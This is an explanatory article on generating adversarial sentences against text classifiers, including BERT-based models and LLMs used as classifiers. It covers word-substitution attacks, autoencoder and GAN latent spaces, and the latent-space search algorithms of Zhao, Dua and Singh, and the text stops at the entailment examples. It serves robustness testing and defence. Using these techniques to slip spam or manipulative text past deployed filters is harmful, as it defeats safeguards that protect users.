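# Generating adversarial sentences with trained generative models, and why the methods struggle with long texts

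## What adversarial sentences are and how a generative model can produce them

An adversarial sentence is one that a text classifier labels wrongly but people would still label correctly. A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. Researchers construct adversarial sentences mostly to find out how easily a classifier fails. The classifier being tested is called the target classifier. The more common method is to edit individual words of an existing text. The alternative is to produce the whole sentence with a generative model, a neural network that has learned to write text resembling its training data.

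A very small change to a sentence can make a classifier fail. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a one-line review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled the review negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

### Why text is harder than images

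The idea comes from image recognition. A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, and a researcher can add to each number an amount too small for anyone to see, chosen so that together the additions change the classifier's label. The picture still looks the same, so its correct label hasn't changed.

This does not carry over to text. A sentence is a string of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", so there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two sentences are. For an image, the researcher can also compute a gradient, which shows how to shift each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Replacing a word is a discrete change, so a gradient helps only indirectly in choosing the new word.

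Readers can also see any change to a text's wording, a premise of *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which presented an early word-replacement attack. Invisible characters are an exception, but they exploit the way computers store text and have little to do with language. An attack therefore has to preserve the text's meaning, or at least the part that decides the label. Changing one word can be enough to alter that part. Deleting "not" from "I would not go back", for example, changes the correct label. In an example from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), an attacker changes "the movie is good" to "the movie is bad", and the classifier's label flips. The attack is invalid because the new label is correct.

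Morris and colleagues define an attack as successful if the altered text changes the classifier's output and satisfies constraints that the tester chooses for the task, which cover meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They also point out that preserving the meaning does not always preserve the correct label. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

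### What a word-substitution attack does

A typical word-substitution attack removes each word of a text in turn and measures how far the target classifier's confidence falls. It then replaces the word that matters most with alternatives from a thesaurus, or with words that have similar numerical representations, until the label changes. For example, a classifier might correctly label the invented review "The waiter was cool about our late arrival" as positive, with "cool" mattering most. Replacing "cool" with "relaxed" leaves the label positive. Replacing it with "chilly" changes the label to negative, which the program counts as a success, but a person would also call the new review negative because "chilly" implies that the waiter was annoyed. If the program then replaces "late", it may produce "our tardy arrival", which is stilted but keeps the meaning, or "our deceased arrival", which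 is nonsense.

Real attacks make the same mistakes. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" and "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) sort such attacks by the source of their replacement words, and each source has its own weakness. A thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. Representations learned from word contexts place "fast" close to "slow" because the two words appear in similar contexts.

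How often this spoils the result depends heavily on the attack. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about the output of nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered reviews, so the substitutions account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For two of the attacks, participants gave the original label to only 55.4% of the texts, which is close to chance, while the results for four others did not differ significantly from those for the unaltered reviews. TextFooler was among those four, which suggests that a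 text can change considerably in wording and meaning and still keep its label.

Researchers are still developing word-substitution attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, 2026) reports one that, in its best case, cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% but changed almost twice as many words as the two attacks it was compared with.

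From the same invented review, a generative model might produce "The waiter didn't mind that we came late", which no series of synonym swaps would reach. But nothing prevents the model from changing the rest of the sentence too. A word-substitution attack on a 300-word review may leave 290 words exactly as the reviewer wrote them, whereas a generator has to produce all 300. This is a large part of why generators have mostly been used for short sentences.

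Surveys do not agree on a name for the generative methods. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) divides attacks into character, word, sentence and multi-level ones, and puts generated sentences at the sentence level. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) instead uses "sentence-level attack" to mean adding a crafted sentence to the input.

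### Encoders, decoders, VAEs and GANs

An encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder turns a vector back into words, usually one at a time. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input sentence. The latent space is the set of all vectors from which the decoder can produce text.

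If the training goes well, nearby vectors decode to similar sentences. The distance between two sentences can then be defined as the distance between their vectors, and a program can move from one vector to another in steps as small as it likes. Text itself has neither such a distance nor such small steps. Many of the steps leave the decoded sentence unchanged, but at some point a word or the whole phrasing changes.

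A plain autoencoder learns to decode only the vectors of actual sentences, so a point between two of them may decode to gibberish. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, addresses this by having the encoder output a small region instead of a single point. The decoder must recover the sentence from any vector drawn at random from that region. Training also keeps all the regions close to one known distribution, normally a bell curve in many dimensions. Drawing a vector from that distribution and decoding it then produces a new sentence.

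A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into artificial data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell artificial data from real data. (Researchers call the discriminator a critic when it outputs a score instead of a probability.) The two networks train against each other, so the generator has to produce more realistic output as the discriminator improves. A GAN has no encoder, so a researcher who wants to start from an existing sentence needs a third network, the inverter, which finds the vector from which the generator would have produced that sentence.

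GANs suit images better than text. The generator learns from the discriminator's error, and Wong (2017) notes in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* that this error is hard to pass back through a choice of discrete words. One remedy, used by the adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), is to run the GAN on an autoencoder's vectors and have the decoder turn them into words.

The word "adversarial" can be confusing because it has several meanings. In the name of a GAN, it refers to the contest between the two networks during training, and most GANs have nothing to do with misleading a classifier. "Adversarial training" usually means retraining a classifier on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

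### Two ways to get an adversarial sentence out of a generator

One procedure searches the latent space. The program turns the original sentence into a vector, shifts the vector slightly in many random directions, decodes each shifted vector into a sentence, and submits the sentences to the target classifier. Among those that receive a different label, it picks the one whose vector is nearest to the original. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) applied this method to images and text in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They trained their generator only to model ordinary sentences, without information about any target, so they could use the same one against three different classifiers. However, every new sentence needs a separate search with many queries.

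The other procedure trains the generator against a fixed target classifier, rewarding output that the classifier mislabels. After training, the generator produces candidates in a single pass, without a search. Wong trained a generator this way to rewrite spam so that a spam filter would rate it as less spam-like.

A generator trained only to make a sentiment classifier label its text "negative" will probably learn to write negative reviews, because that is the easiest way to get the label. The training therefore needs a second objective to prevent this. Wong added a reward for similarity to the original message, measured by a separate autoencoder. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, used one discriminator for each class, so that a text meant as a positive review had to resemble real positive reviews.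 Even with a second objective, the generator learns the weaknesses of one target classifier, so a tester may have to train again for a new one.

Both procedures can either rewrite a given text or write one from scratch. To write from scratch, the program chooses a class, draws a random vector and decodes it. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018) did this for images in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* by searching a GAN's latent space, and called the results "unrestricted" adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues did it for text with a VAE trained to attack, which can also rewrite an input.

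They argue for writing from scratch because labelled texts are scarce, and a method that rewrites needs one for every adversarial sentence it produces. But a text without an original has no established label. The tester knows only which class was requested, so someone has to read the text to see whether it belongs there.

### What the tester can see, and what the tester measures

Methods differ in how much access to the target they need. With white-box access, the tester has the target's parameters and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the tester sees only the target's outputs. Some black-box methods need more detailed outputs than others. The search of Zhao and colleagues needs only the predicted label, Wong's training needs the classifier's confidence, and Singh's attack needs the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. The method of Ren and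 colleagues needs white-box access while the generator is training, but no access to the target afterwards.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted or generated texts that the target mislabels. For a method that rewrites existing texts, it is normally the share of originals for which the method found at least one success, possibly after thousands of tries. For a generator that writes from scratch, every text it produces counts, so the two rates should not be compared directly.

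Validity is the share of generated texts to which people still give the intended label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) measures it by majority vote among three annotators, a common arrangement. A success rate is hard to interpret without validity. If a generator misled the target model with 80% of its texts, and people gave the intended label to 70% of those, only 56% of its output would be adversarial sentences.

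Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation, but a value is informative only when compared with others from the same dataset. In the same 2019 work, four attack variants produced perplexities between roughly 113 and 138 on whole film reviews and between 287 and 357 on single review sentences. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a text has kept its original label, since a positive review changed to "the movie is bad" would still be fluent.

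A text is coherent when its sentences agree in topic, reference and argument. A hotel review that praises the pool in its first sentence and complains in its third that there is no pool can be fluent throughout but still incoherent. Coherence is rarely an issue for a single short sentence.

### Who does this, and in what order

The main users are people who test classifiers or want to make them more robust. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish two motives: attack, to examine how robust a model is, and defence, to make it more robust by using the examples found. Spammers could use the same tools to get past filters, and Ren and colleagues discuss an attacker who floods a system that monitors public opinion. The target can also be a large language model that sorts texts by following an instruction, as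 in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025). That paper uses the usual definition of an adversarial sentence, in which the meaning stays the same but the label changes.

For a tester the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose the target classifier, and collect ordinary texts of the kind it will meet in use.
2. Train an autoencoder or another generative model on those texts, and check that it reproduces sentences it has not seen.
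3. Search near the vectors of chosen sentences for neighbours that the target mislabels, or train the generator to attack the target and draw texts from it.
4. Have people label the results, discard those whose right label has changed, and check the remainder for meaning and fluency.
5. If the classifier handles paragraphs or documents, move to longer texts and check coherence as well.
6. Use the surviving sentences to compare classifiers, or add them to the training data with their correct labels and test the retrained classifier on fresh ones.

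Testers often skimp on the fourth step because it needs people, while the others need only computing time. Without it, they can't tell whether a generator has found real errors in the classifier or has changed the sentiment of its reviews.

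## Training an autoencoder that maps sentences to vectors and back

A search around a sentence's vector works only if the autoencoder meets three requirements. Encoding a sentence and decoding the vector must return the same sentence, or the search starts from a different one. Nearby vectors must decode to similar sentences. Every vector that the search visits must decode to a real sentence, including vectors that no training sentence maps to.

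### Why these demands conflict

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct sentences usually learns little else. The encoder only has to give each sentence a vector that the decoder can tell apart from the others, and training doesn't reward it for placing similar sentences close together. *Cosmos* (2025), a paper on compressing texts into vectors, points out that large parts of the vector space then correspond to no text.

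In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used a plain autoencoder to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" as vectors, then decoded points along the straight line between them. The results included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal".

Even an autoencoder that reconstructs text almost perfectly can produce unrelated text when a vector changes slightly. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes one such autoencoder, whose encoder had packed information into the vectors as efficiently as possible, with no redundancy to absorb small errors. The remedy was to make the autoencoder variational and to delete some information at random during training, so that the vectors had to carry it redundantly.

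Most remedies, like the VAE, make the decoder recover each sentence from a region instead of a point. If the regions are wide, they overlap, and a vector in the overlap could stand for more than one sentence. Confusing two sentences adds less to the training loss when they share most of their words, so training tends to bring similar sentences together. But the decoder reconstructs fewer sentences exactly. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) found this trade-off when comparing differently trained models. Those with higher BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with the original, typically had less continuous spaces and produced worse sentences from random vectors.

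### ARAE: a GAN trained on the vectors

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adversarially regularized autoencoder, which has four networks. The paper's first author is not the Zhao who, with Dua and Singh, later used the model for attacks.

The encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a running state. Its final state, scaled to length 1, is the sentence's code, a vector of 300 numbers. The decoder is another LSTM. At each step, it takes the code and the previous word and outputs a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The other two networks are a generator, which turns 100 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution into an artificial code, and a critic.

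Each round of training runs as follows, where x is a sentence and s is random noise.

1. Encode a batch of real sentences and update the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss, −log p(x | enc(x)). The loss is zero only if the decoder gives every correct word a probability of 1.
2. Update the critic f to raise the gap between its average score for real codes and its average score for artificial ones, E[f(enc(x))] − E[f(gen(s))]. After each update, clip the critic's weights to a narrow range, here −0.01 to 0.01, which limits how quickly the score can change from one point to the next. The critic gets five updates per round.
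3. Hold the critic fixed and update the encoder and the generator to lower the same gap. Real and artificial codes move towards each other.

With the limit on the critic, the largest gap it can reach approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of codes, up to a scale factor. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The objective is therefore the reconstruction loss plus a weight times the Wasserstein distance.

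The third step produces the smoothing. The generator is a small network with simple input, so it cannot reproduce an irregular scatter of isolated points. For the two sets of codes to match, the encoder has to arrange its own in a simpler shape. Zhao, Kim and colleagues support this mainly by experiment, and they concede that a learned generator constrains the codes less than a fixed distribution would. But when they tried a fixed bell curve, the model generated the same few sentences repeatedly, which GAN researchers call mode collapse.

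The ARAE paper tests the smoothing by swapping words in a sentence, encoding the scrambled version and measuring the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the original, where lower is better. With no swaps, the plain autoencoder scored 1.06 and ARAE 2.19. In natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 11% for the exact sentence. ARAE did better after one swap, at 4.07 against 4.51, and after four, at 7.47 against 9.97. Given "A woman sunglasses wearing", ARAE returned "A woman wearing sunglasses", while the plain autoencoder returned "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses". ARAE reconstructs intact sentences less accurately but tolerates disturbance better, as expected from the conflict above.

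"Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" also tests sentences decoded from random codes, using two measures for which lower is better. Forward perplexity is measured on the generated sentences, with a language model trained on real ones. Reverse perplexity is measured on real sentences, with a language model trained on 100,000 generated ones, so a generator that keeps repeating itself scores badly. ARAE had a forward perplexity of 44.3 and a reverse perplexity of 82.2, compared with 87.8 and 97.3 for the plain autoencoder. An ordinary language model wrote far more fluent sentences than ARAE, with a forward perplexity of 18.8, but covered the real data slightly less well, with a reverse perplexity of 90.6. Many of ARAE's sentences make little sense. The printed samples include "The dogs are sleeping in bed" but also "The man got stolen with young dinner bag".

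All of this work used short texts. The sentences came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which mostly describes everyday scenes, and one experiment used only those under 15 words. The researchers tested the model only on simple structures such as short sentences, and they describe documents as an open problem. Zhao, Dua and Singh trained their version on sentences of at most 10 words from the same corpus. They replaced the LSTM encoder with a convolutional network, which reads windows of neighbouring words, because it gave more coherent sentences. They also added an inverter so that they could search over the 100 noise values. Both groups found that the results of training depended heavily on the settings and on the relative sizes of the networks.

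### The VAE loss and posterior collapse

A VAE smooths its space without a critic. For each dimension i of the vector, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and training draws the value zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise from a standard bell curve. The loss for a sentence x is

−E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, averaged over vectors z drawn from the sentence's region q(z | x). The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that region is from p(z), the standard bell curve that all sentences share. For bell curves it equals ½ Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1), which is zero only if every mean μᵢ is 0 and every spread σᵢ is 1. The weight β is 1 in a standard VAE. At β = 0, the spreads can shrink almost to zero, and the model becomes a plain autoencoder. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational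 Models* reports nearly the same outcome at a constant weight of 0.001.

The KL term, averaged over sentences, is also an upper limit on how much information the vectors carry about their sentences. If it falls to zero, the encoder maps every sentence to the same region, so the vectors carry no information. This failure is called posterior collapse, or KL-vanishing.

Text VAEs are prone to ignoring the vector. The decoder predicts each word from the vector and the correct previous words, and the previous words alone are enough for a good language model. Early in training the vector is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the words. Once it ignores the vector, storing information there no longer improves its predictions, and the training loss is lowest when every region equals the bell curve. Bowman and colleagues found that most training runs ended this way under most settings.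 Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained a VAE of the same kind for comparison, and it also ignored its vectors.

One remedy is to raise the KL weight gradually from zero to 1. The encoder first learns to store as much as it can, and the rising weight then forces the regions to spread out. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) increases the weight linearly over the first 20,000 of 1,000,000 training steps. In the runs of Bowman and colleagues, the KL term typically rose sharply at first, dropped once the weight reached 1, and then slowly rose again.

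The other remedy, word dropout, weakens the decoder. During training, a marker for an unknown word replaces some of the previous words at random, so the decoder has to get the missing information from the vector. *Dynamic Canvas* dropped 30% of the words. Bowman and colleagues compared several rates by decoding random vectors. With no words dropped, their printed samples were stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. With 25% dropped, one sample was "she put her hand on his shoulder and followed him to the door". With all words dropped, the output was incoherent, with strings like "i i hear some of of of".

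Even with these remedies, a vector may hold very little information. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the VAE of Bowman and colleagues had an average KL term of 2. That can distinguish about seven equally likely alternatives (e² ≈ 7.4), far too few to identify a sentence. When they removed all the previous words from the decoder's input, the KL term rose to 15, or roughly three million alternatives, but the total loss on test sentences rose from 101 to 125.

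Their model trained on novels returned "i went to the kitchen" unchanged, but it turned "how are you doing?" into "what are you doing?" and "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time". An attack that searched near the vector for the last sentence would be testing the classifier on an unrelated sentence. They also report that reconstructions became less faithful as sentences got longer.

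A small step along a smooth path can also change a sentence's label. When Bowman and colleagues decoded points between two random vectors, a single step changed "i want to be with you" to "i do n't want to be with you". Both sentences are grammatical and differ by one word, so the path counts as smooth, but a sentiment label would probably change. Bowman and colleagues also observe that sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment can have similar vectors, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile". Nothing in the VAE or ARAE loss gives extra weight to changes of sentiment.

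### Decoding along a parse tree

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) keeps the sentence's grammar out of the vector. Its autoencoder works on a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", the verb "ended" is at the top of the tree, and "series" is linked to it as its object.

The encoder works up the parse tree from the bottom. At each word, it adds up the states of the words that depend on it, each combined with a vector for the type of relation (subject, object and so on), and passes the result through an LSTM cell. The state at the root represents the whole sentence. The decoder works down the same tree from the root, level by level. It computes each new word from the word above it, that word's state, and the relation between the two words. Training uses the ordinary reconstruction loss, except that the decoder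 receives the parse as well as the vector.

The parse fixes the number of words and their grammatical roles, so the vector only has to determine which words fill the positions. Changing the vector cannot turn a statement into a fragment with no verb slot, as can happen with a plain autoencoder. Information also passes through fewer steps, since a word near the end of a sentence may be only two or three links from the root of the parse tree.

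The tree also lets an attack change either the root's vector or the vectors of individual words. Changing the root's vector can affect every word, and turned the sentence above into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". Changing word vectors can alter just one word, as when "I had an emergency situation" became "I had an appalled situation". Both results keep the sentence's structure, but neither is good English, so the parse does not guarantee grammatical output. It also rules out any paraphrase with a different structure, and the parser's mistakes carry over into the output. The reconstruction loss contains no smoothing term. T3 relies on keeping the change to the vector small during its attack, which adds the decoded sentence to a paragraph.

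### From recurrent networks to pretrained Transformers

A recurrent encoder has to carry the start of a sentence through every later step, whereas each position in a Transformer can draw directly on every other. In *SALSA-TEXT*, Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) rebuilt two autoencoders, ARAE and the adversarial autoencoder (AAE), with Transformer parts. The AAE has a fixed distribution where ARAE has a generator. They trained the old and new versions on news sentences averaging about 23 words, and native English speakers rated the generated sentences.

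| Model | Reverse perplexity (lower is better) | Forward perplexity (lower is better) | Human fluency rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, original | 10,309 | 88 | 2.60 |
| AAE, Transformer | 822 | 61 | 2.70 |
| ARAE, original | 8,857 | 37 | 2.85 |
| ARAE, Transformer | 1,008 | 106 | 2.65 |

The original ARAE had the best forward perplexity and human ratings, but it had collapsed. All six of its printed samples begin with "A man", and nearly all are about crimes. Raters could not see the repetition because they judged the sentences one at a time. The Transformer version's sentences were far more varied but hardly good. In one, a company "is planning to open its first wedding". Raters gave them 2.65 out of 5 for fluency, so the paper's description of them as sentences of quality is generous.

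Those networks still learned English from scratch. In *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) instead started from two pretrained models, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. A linear map turns BERT's summary state for the sentence into the latent vector. They feed this vector to GPT-2 as an extra item that every layer can attend to, and also add it to each word's representation. The first method worked much better when they tested the two separately.

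A pretrained decoder is an excellent language model, which ought to make collapse more likely. To guard against this, Li and colleagues ran the KL weight through ten cycles, keeping it at zero for half of each cycle, raising it to 1 over the next quarter and holding it there for the last. They also set a threshold for each dimension, below which reducing the KL term brings no further gain, so the vector can keep some information without a penalty. On the Penn Treebank, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 increased the information in the vector from 3.78 to 4.29 and left perplexity almost unchanged (23.58 and 23.66). They trained on about two million Wikipedia sentences with a maximum length of 64, which is well beyond ARAE's range, but these were still single sentences.

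Recent language VAEs generally use this design, with pretrained Transformers as both encoder and decoder, and most keep the bell curve as their shared distribution, according to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026). Much of the newest work on text autoencoders serves diffusion models, which generate a vector by removing noise from it in steps and then decode it. The generated vectors are never exact, so designers need a decoder that tolerates small errors, and a tester needs much the same thing. Many of these systems now encode a text as several vectors. *Cosmos* uses 16 for a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). *DiLaDiff* (2026) found that reconstruction improved as the latent space grew, up to about twofold compression, but that adding capacity without adjusting the regularization produced an ill-conditioned space.

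*Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) uses large language models as the autoencoder. The midpoint between the vectors of two unrelated texts often decodes to recognizable, locally coherent text, but meaning does not change reliably along the path between them. Pretraining seems to have largely fixed incoherent output like "horses the favorite any animal", but the distance between two vectors still does not measure how much their texts differ in meaning.

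### Tests to run before an attack

The simplest test is to encode and decode held-out sentences and count how many come back unchanged at each length. The decoder must predict each word from the words it has already generated. If it is given the correct previous words instead, as in training, even a collapsed VAE will predict many words correctly. When reconstruction fails, the decoder produces fluent sentences about something else, like the setting sun that became laughter. This usually happens in longer sentences first. It also helps to check the errors for lost negations and swapped sentiment words, because these change a sentence's label before the adversarial search begins.

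An autoencoder can reconstruct texts well without the space around their vectors being usable. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) compared four latent spaces on 100 pairs of texts by decoding 101 evenly spaced points between each pair's vectors. All four spaces reconstructed the texts at the ends accurately. In the middle, the perplexity of text decoded from the smoothest space peaked about a third as high as in a near-identical design whose encoder was not trained jointly with the diffusion model.

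The tester should also decode random points, some between the vectors of real sentences and some from the distribution the model samples from, which is the bell curve for a VAE and the generator's output for ARAE. Gaps in the space show up as ungrammatical strings and a jump in perplexity. Collapse shows up as repetition, which is easy to miss when reading sentences one at a time, so the tester should count distinct sentences or compute reverse perplexity. In a VAE, a KL term close to zero is also a sign of collapse during training. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) treats the term as a diagnostic and shows that a VAE trained without a gradually rising KL weight generated nearly identical sentences.

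The last test is to read the neighbours of a few dozen sentences at increasing distances. If the decoder chooses words at random, its random seed has to stay fixed, as in the noise tests of *DiLaDiff*, or the tester will mistake the decoder's own variation for an effect of the vector. Small changes to the vector sometimes have almost no effect on the text. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs*, one model's output was 99.9% similar in wording after noise of size 1.0, but only 26% similar at 2.0. A search that stayed below 1.0 would repeatedly submit the same text to the classifier, while one that began at 2.0 would start with texts mostly different from the original. The useful range is between these sizes and differs from model to model.

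Neighbours can also be fluent and close in wording but unsuitable for the task because their correct label differs from the original's. Zhao, Dua and Singh list five neighbours of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", including "A man is playing an accordion" and "A man is playing with an elephant". Both keep the original's label if the classifier detects whether a sentence mentions a person, but both change it if the classifier identifies musical instruments.

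If many neighbours change the label, the tester can try to separate the label from the rest of the vector. Zhao, Kim and colleagues did this to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment. They trained the encoder to remove sentiment from the vector and gave each sentiment its own decoder. To keep the label, a tester could use the original label's decoder instead. This would only partly help. Crowdworkers who judged 1,000 of the rewritten sentences found the intended sentiment in 74%.

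## Searching near a sentence's vector for a misclassified neighbour

Zhao, Dua and Singh searched the latent space of an ARAE at random. They shifted the generator's input, a vector of 100 noise values, rather than its output, a 300-number code. The generator is trained to produce plausible codes from that kind of noise, so a slightly shifted noise vector should still lead to a real sentence. To start from an existing sentence, the inverter must first find its noise values.

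### The inverter

Zhao and colleagues trained the ARAE first and then trained the inverter on top of it. For an inverter I, a generator G, a real data item x and random noise z, the general form of the loss is

‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · L(z, I(G(z))),

averaged over real data and noise, with the weight λ equal to 1. The reconstruction term, on the left, sends a real item to its vector and back and measures how much it has changed. The term on the right makes the round trip from the other end, from noise to data and back to noise. Without it, the inverter could give real items vectors unlike any that the generator met in training, and the neighbours of such vectors would probably decode badly.

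For text, the reconstruction term becomes ‖G(I(c)) − c‖, where c is the encoder's code for the sentence. It compares codes because one sentence cannot be subtracted from another. L is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, whereas for images Zhao and colleagues used ordinary distance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares the loss with that of CycleGAN, an image model that also trains on round trips. Here, though, the generator finishes training before the inverter starts, so the inverter has to work with the space the generator has already learned.

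The text version of the loss has no term for the words themselves, so a small error in the code can still change the sentence.

### The nearest vector that changes the label

Zhao and colleagues define the natural adversarial example for a sentence x and a target classifier f as

x* = G(z*), where z* minimizes ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ over all vectors z̃ with f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

For text, G here includes the decoder. The definition selects the nearest vector to the original sentence's that decodes to a sentence with a different label. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) counts the method as a black-box attack because the vectors come from a separate model, not the target. The method works even on classifiers without gradients, and Zhao and colleagues tried it on one, a random forest that classifies handwritten digits.

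Finding the exact minimum would mean checking every vector, so they approximate it by sampling. Their simpler algorithm searches outwards in thin shells:

1. Record the target's label for the original sentence, compute the starting vector z' = I(x), and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random shifts whose lengths lie between r and r + Δr. Add each to z', decode the result and submit the sentence to the target.
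3. If no label differs from the original's, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the sentence whose vector is closest to z'.

For text, the shell width Δr was 0.01 and N was 100. The training data were the short sentences in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 labelled sentence pairs.

Zhao and colleagues measured the average distance to the adversaries on 1,260 test sentences. It was 0.12 for the weakest of their three classifiers for this corpus and 0.26 for the strongest. With the settings above, the expanding search would reach 0.12 in its twelfth or thirteenth shell, after 1,200 to 1,300 queries, and 0.26 after about 2,600. Searching from all 1,260 sentences would therefore have taken over three million queries for the strongest classifier alone. That is feasible for a tester who runs the classifier locally, but expensive on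 a service that charges for each request.

They used a cheaper algorithm for those measurements, which they call hybrid shrinking search. It starts with a wide range and narrows it:

1. Set the inner limit l to 0 and the outer limit r to a chosen maximum.
2. Draw N shifts with lengths between l and r, and query the target as before.
3. If some labels change, keep the closest such vector, move r in to its distance and reset l to 0. If none change, move l halfway towards r.
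4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until l and r are less than Δr apart.
5. Sample the shell of width Δr just inside r. After a success, move r in to the new distance. After a failure, move r in by Δr. Stop after a fixed number of failures in a row.

Suppose the outer limit is 1, and the search finds an adversary at 0.46 in the first batch and one at 0.27 in the second. If the next batches turn up nothing closer, the gap halves each time and falls below 0.01 after five more batches. The search has then used 700 queries, and each batch in the last step adds 100. The expanding search would have needed about 2,700 queries to reach 0.27. Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search is about four times faster and gives similar results.

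### Is success guaranteed?

Zhao and colleagues write that both algorithms "are guaranteed to find an adversary", whose distance is then an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. The upper limit is sound, because the nearest misclassified vector cannot be further away than one the search has found, but the guarantee needs qualifying.

The expanding search has no maximum radius, so it ends only when it finds a changed label. If the target classifier gave the same label to everything the decoder could generate, the search would run forever. With a real classifier it will almost certainly stop, because at a large enough radius the decoder generates unrelated sentences, some of which will belong to another class. The new label may then be entirely correct.

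The hybrid search fails if no sampled vector within the outer limit changes the label. In that case, l moves up to r, the last step runs out of attempts, and the algorithm returns nothing.

Either search can also miss close adversaries. If 1% of the directions in a shell lead to a changed label, 100 samples will miss all of them about 37% of the time. If only 0.1% do, 100 samples will miss them about 90% of the time. The distance the search returns therefore depends partly on how many samples the tester draws.

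### An inaccurate starting point

Both algorithms measure distance from z', the inverter's estimate, which may not decode to the original sentence. If the original were "The man is walking his dog" and z' decoded to "A man is walking a dog", the sentence would already have changed at distance zero.

This can produce false successes. The algorithms compare each new label with the label of the original sentence, not the label of its reconstruction. If the reconstruction already gets a different label, the expanding search will probably stop in its first shell and report an adversary at a distance close to zero. A tester would conclude that the classifier is extremely fragile, but the inverter may have returned a different sentence.

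The reported distances are small enough to make this a concern. If each of the 100 noise values has a standard deviation of 1, a typical vector has a length of about 10, so a shift of 0.12 is about 1% of that length. Yet the resulting sentences often differ from the originals in several words. Some of that difference may come from the inverter rather than the shift. Decoding z' before the search and comparing the result with the original would show how much.

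Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the inverter's accuracy matters for searching in the right neighbourhood. They found that adjusting z' further while keeping the generator fixed improved the adversarial examples, but give no figures. *AdvExpander* (2020), which presents an attack that lengthens a text instead of generating a whole new one, objects that the original dataset may be too small for the inverter to learn a smooth latent space. The objection applies at least as much to the ARAE, which learned from the same sentences.

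### Examples from textual entailment

For text, Zhao and colleagues attacked three textual entailment classifiers. Each classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They kept the premise unchanged and searched near the hypothesis's vector.

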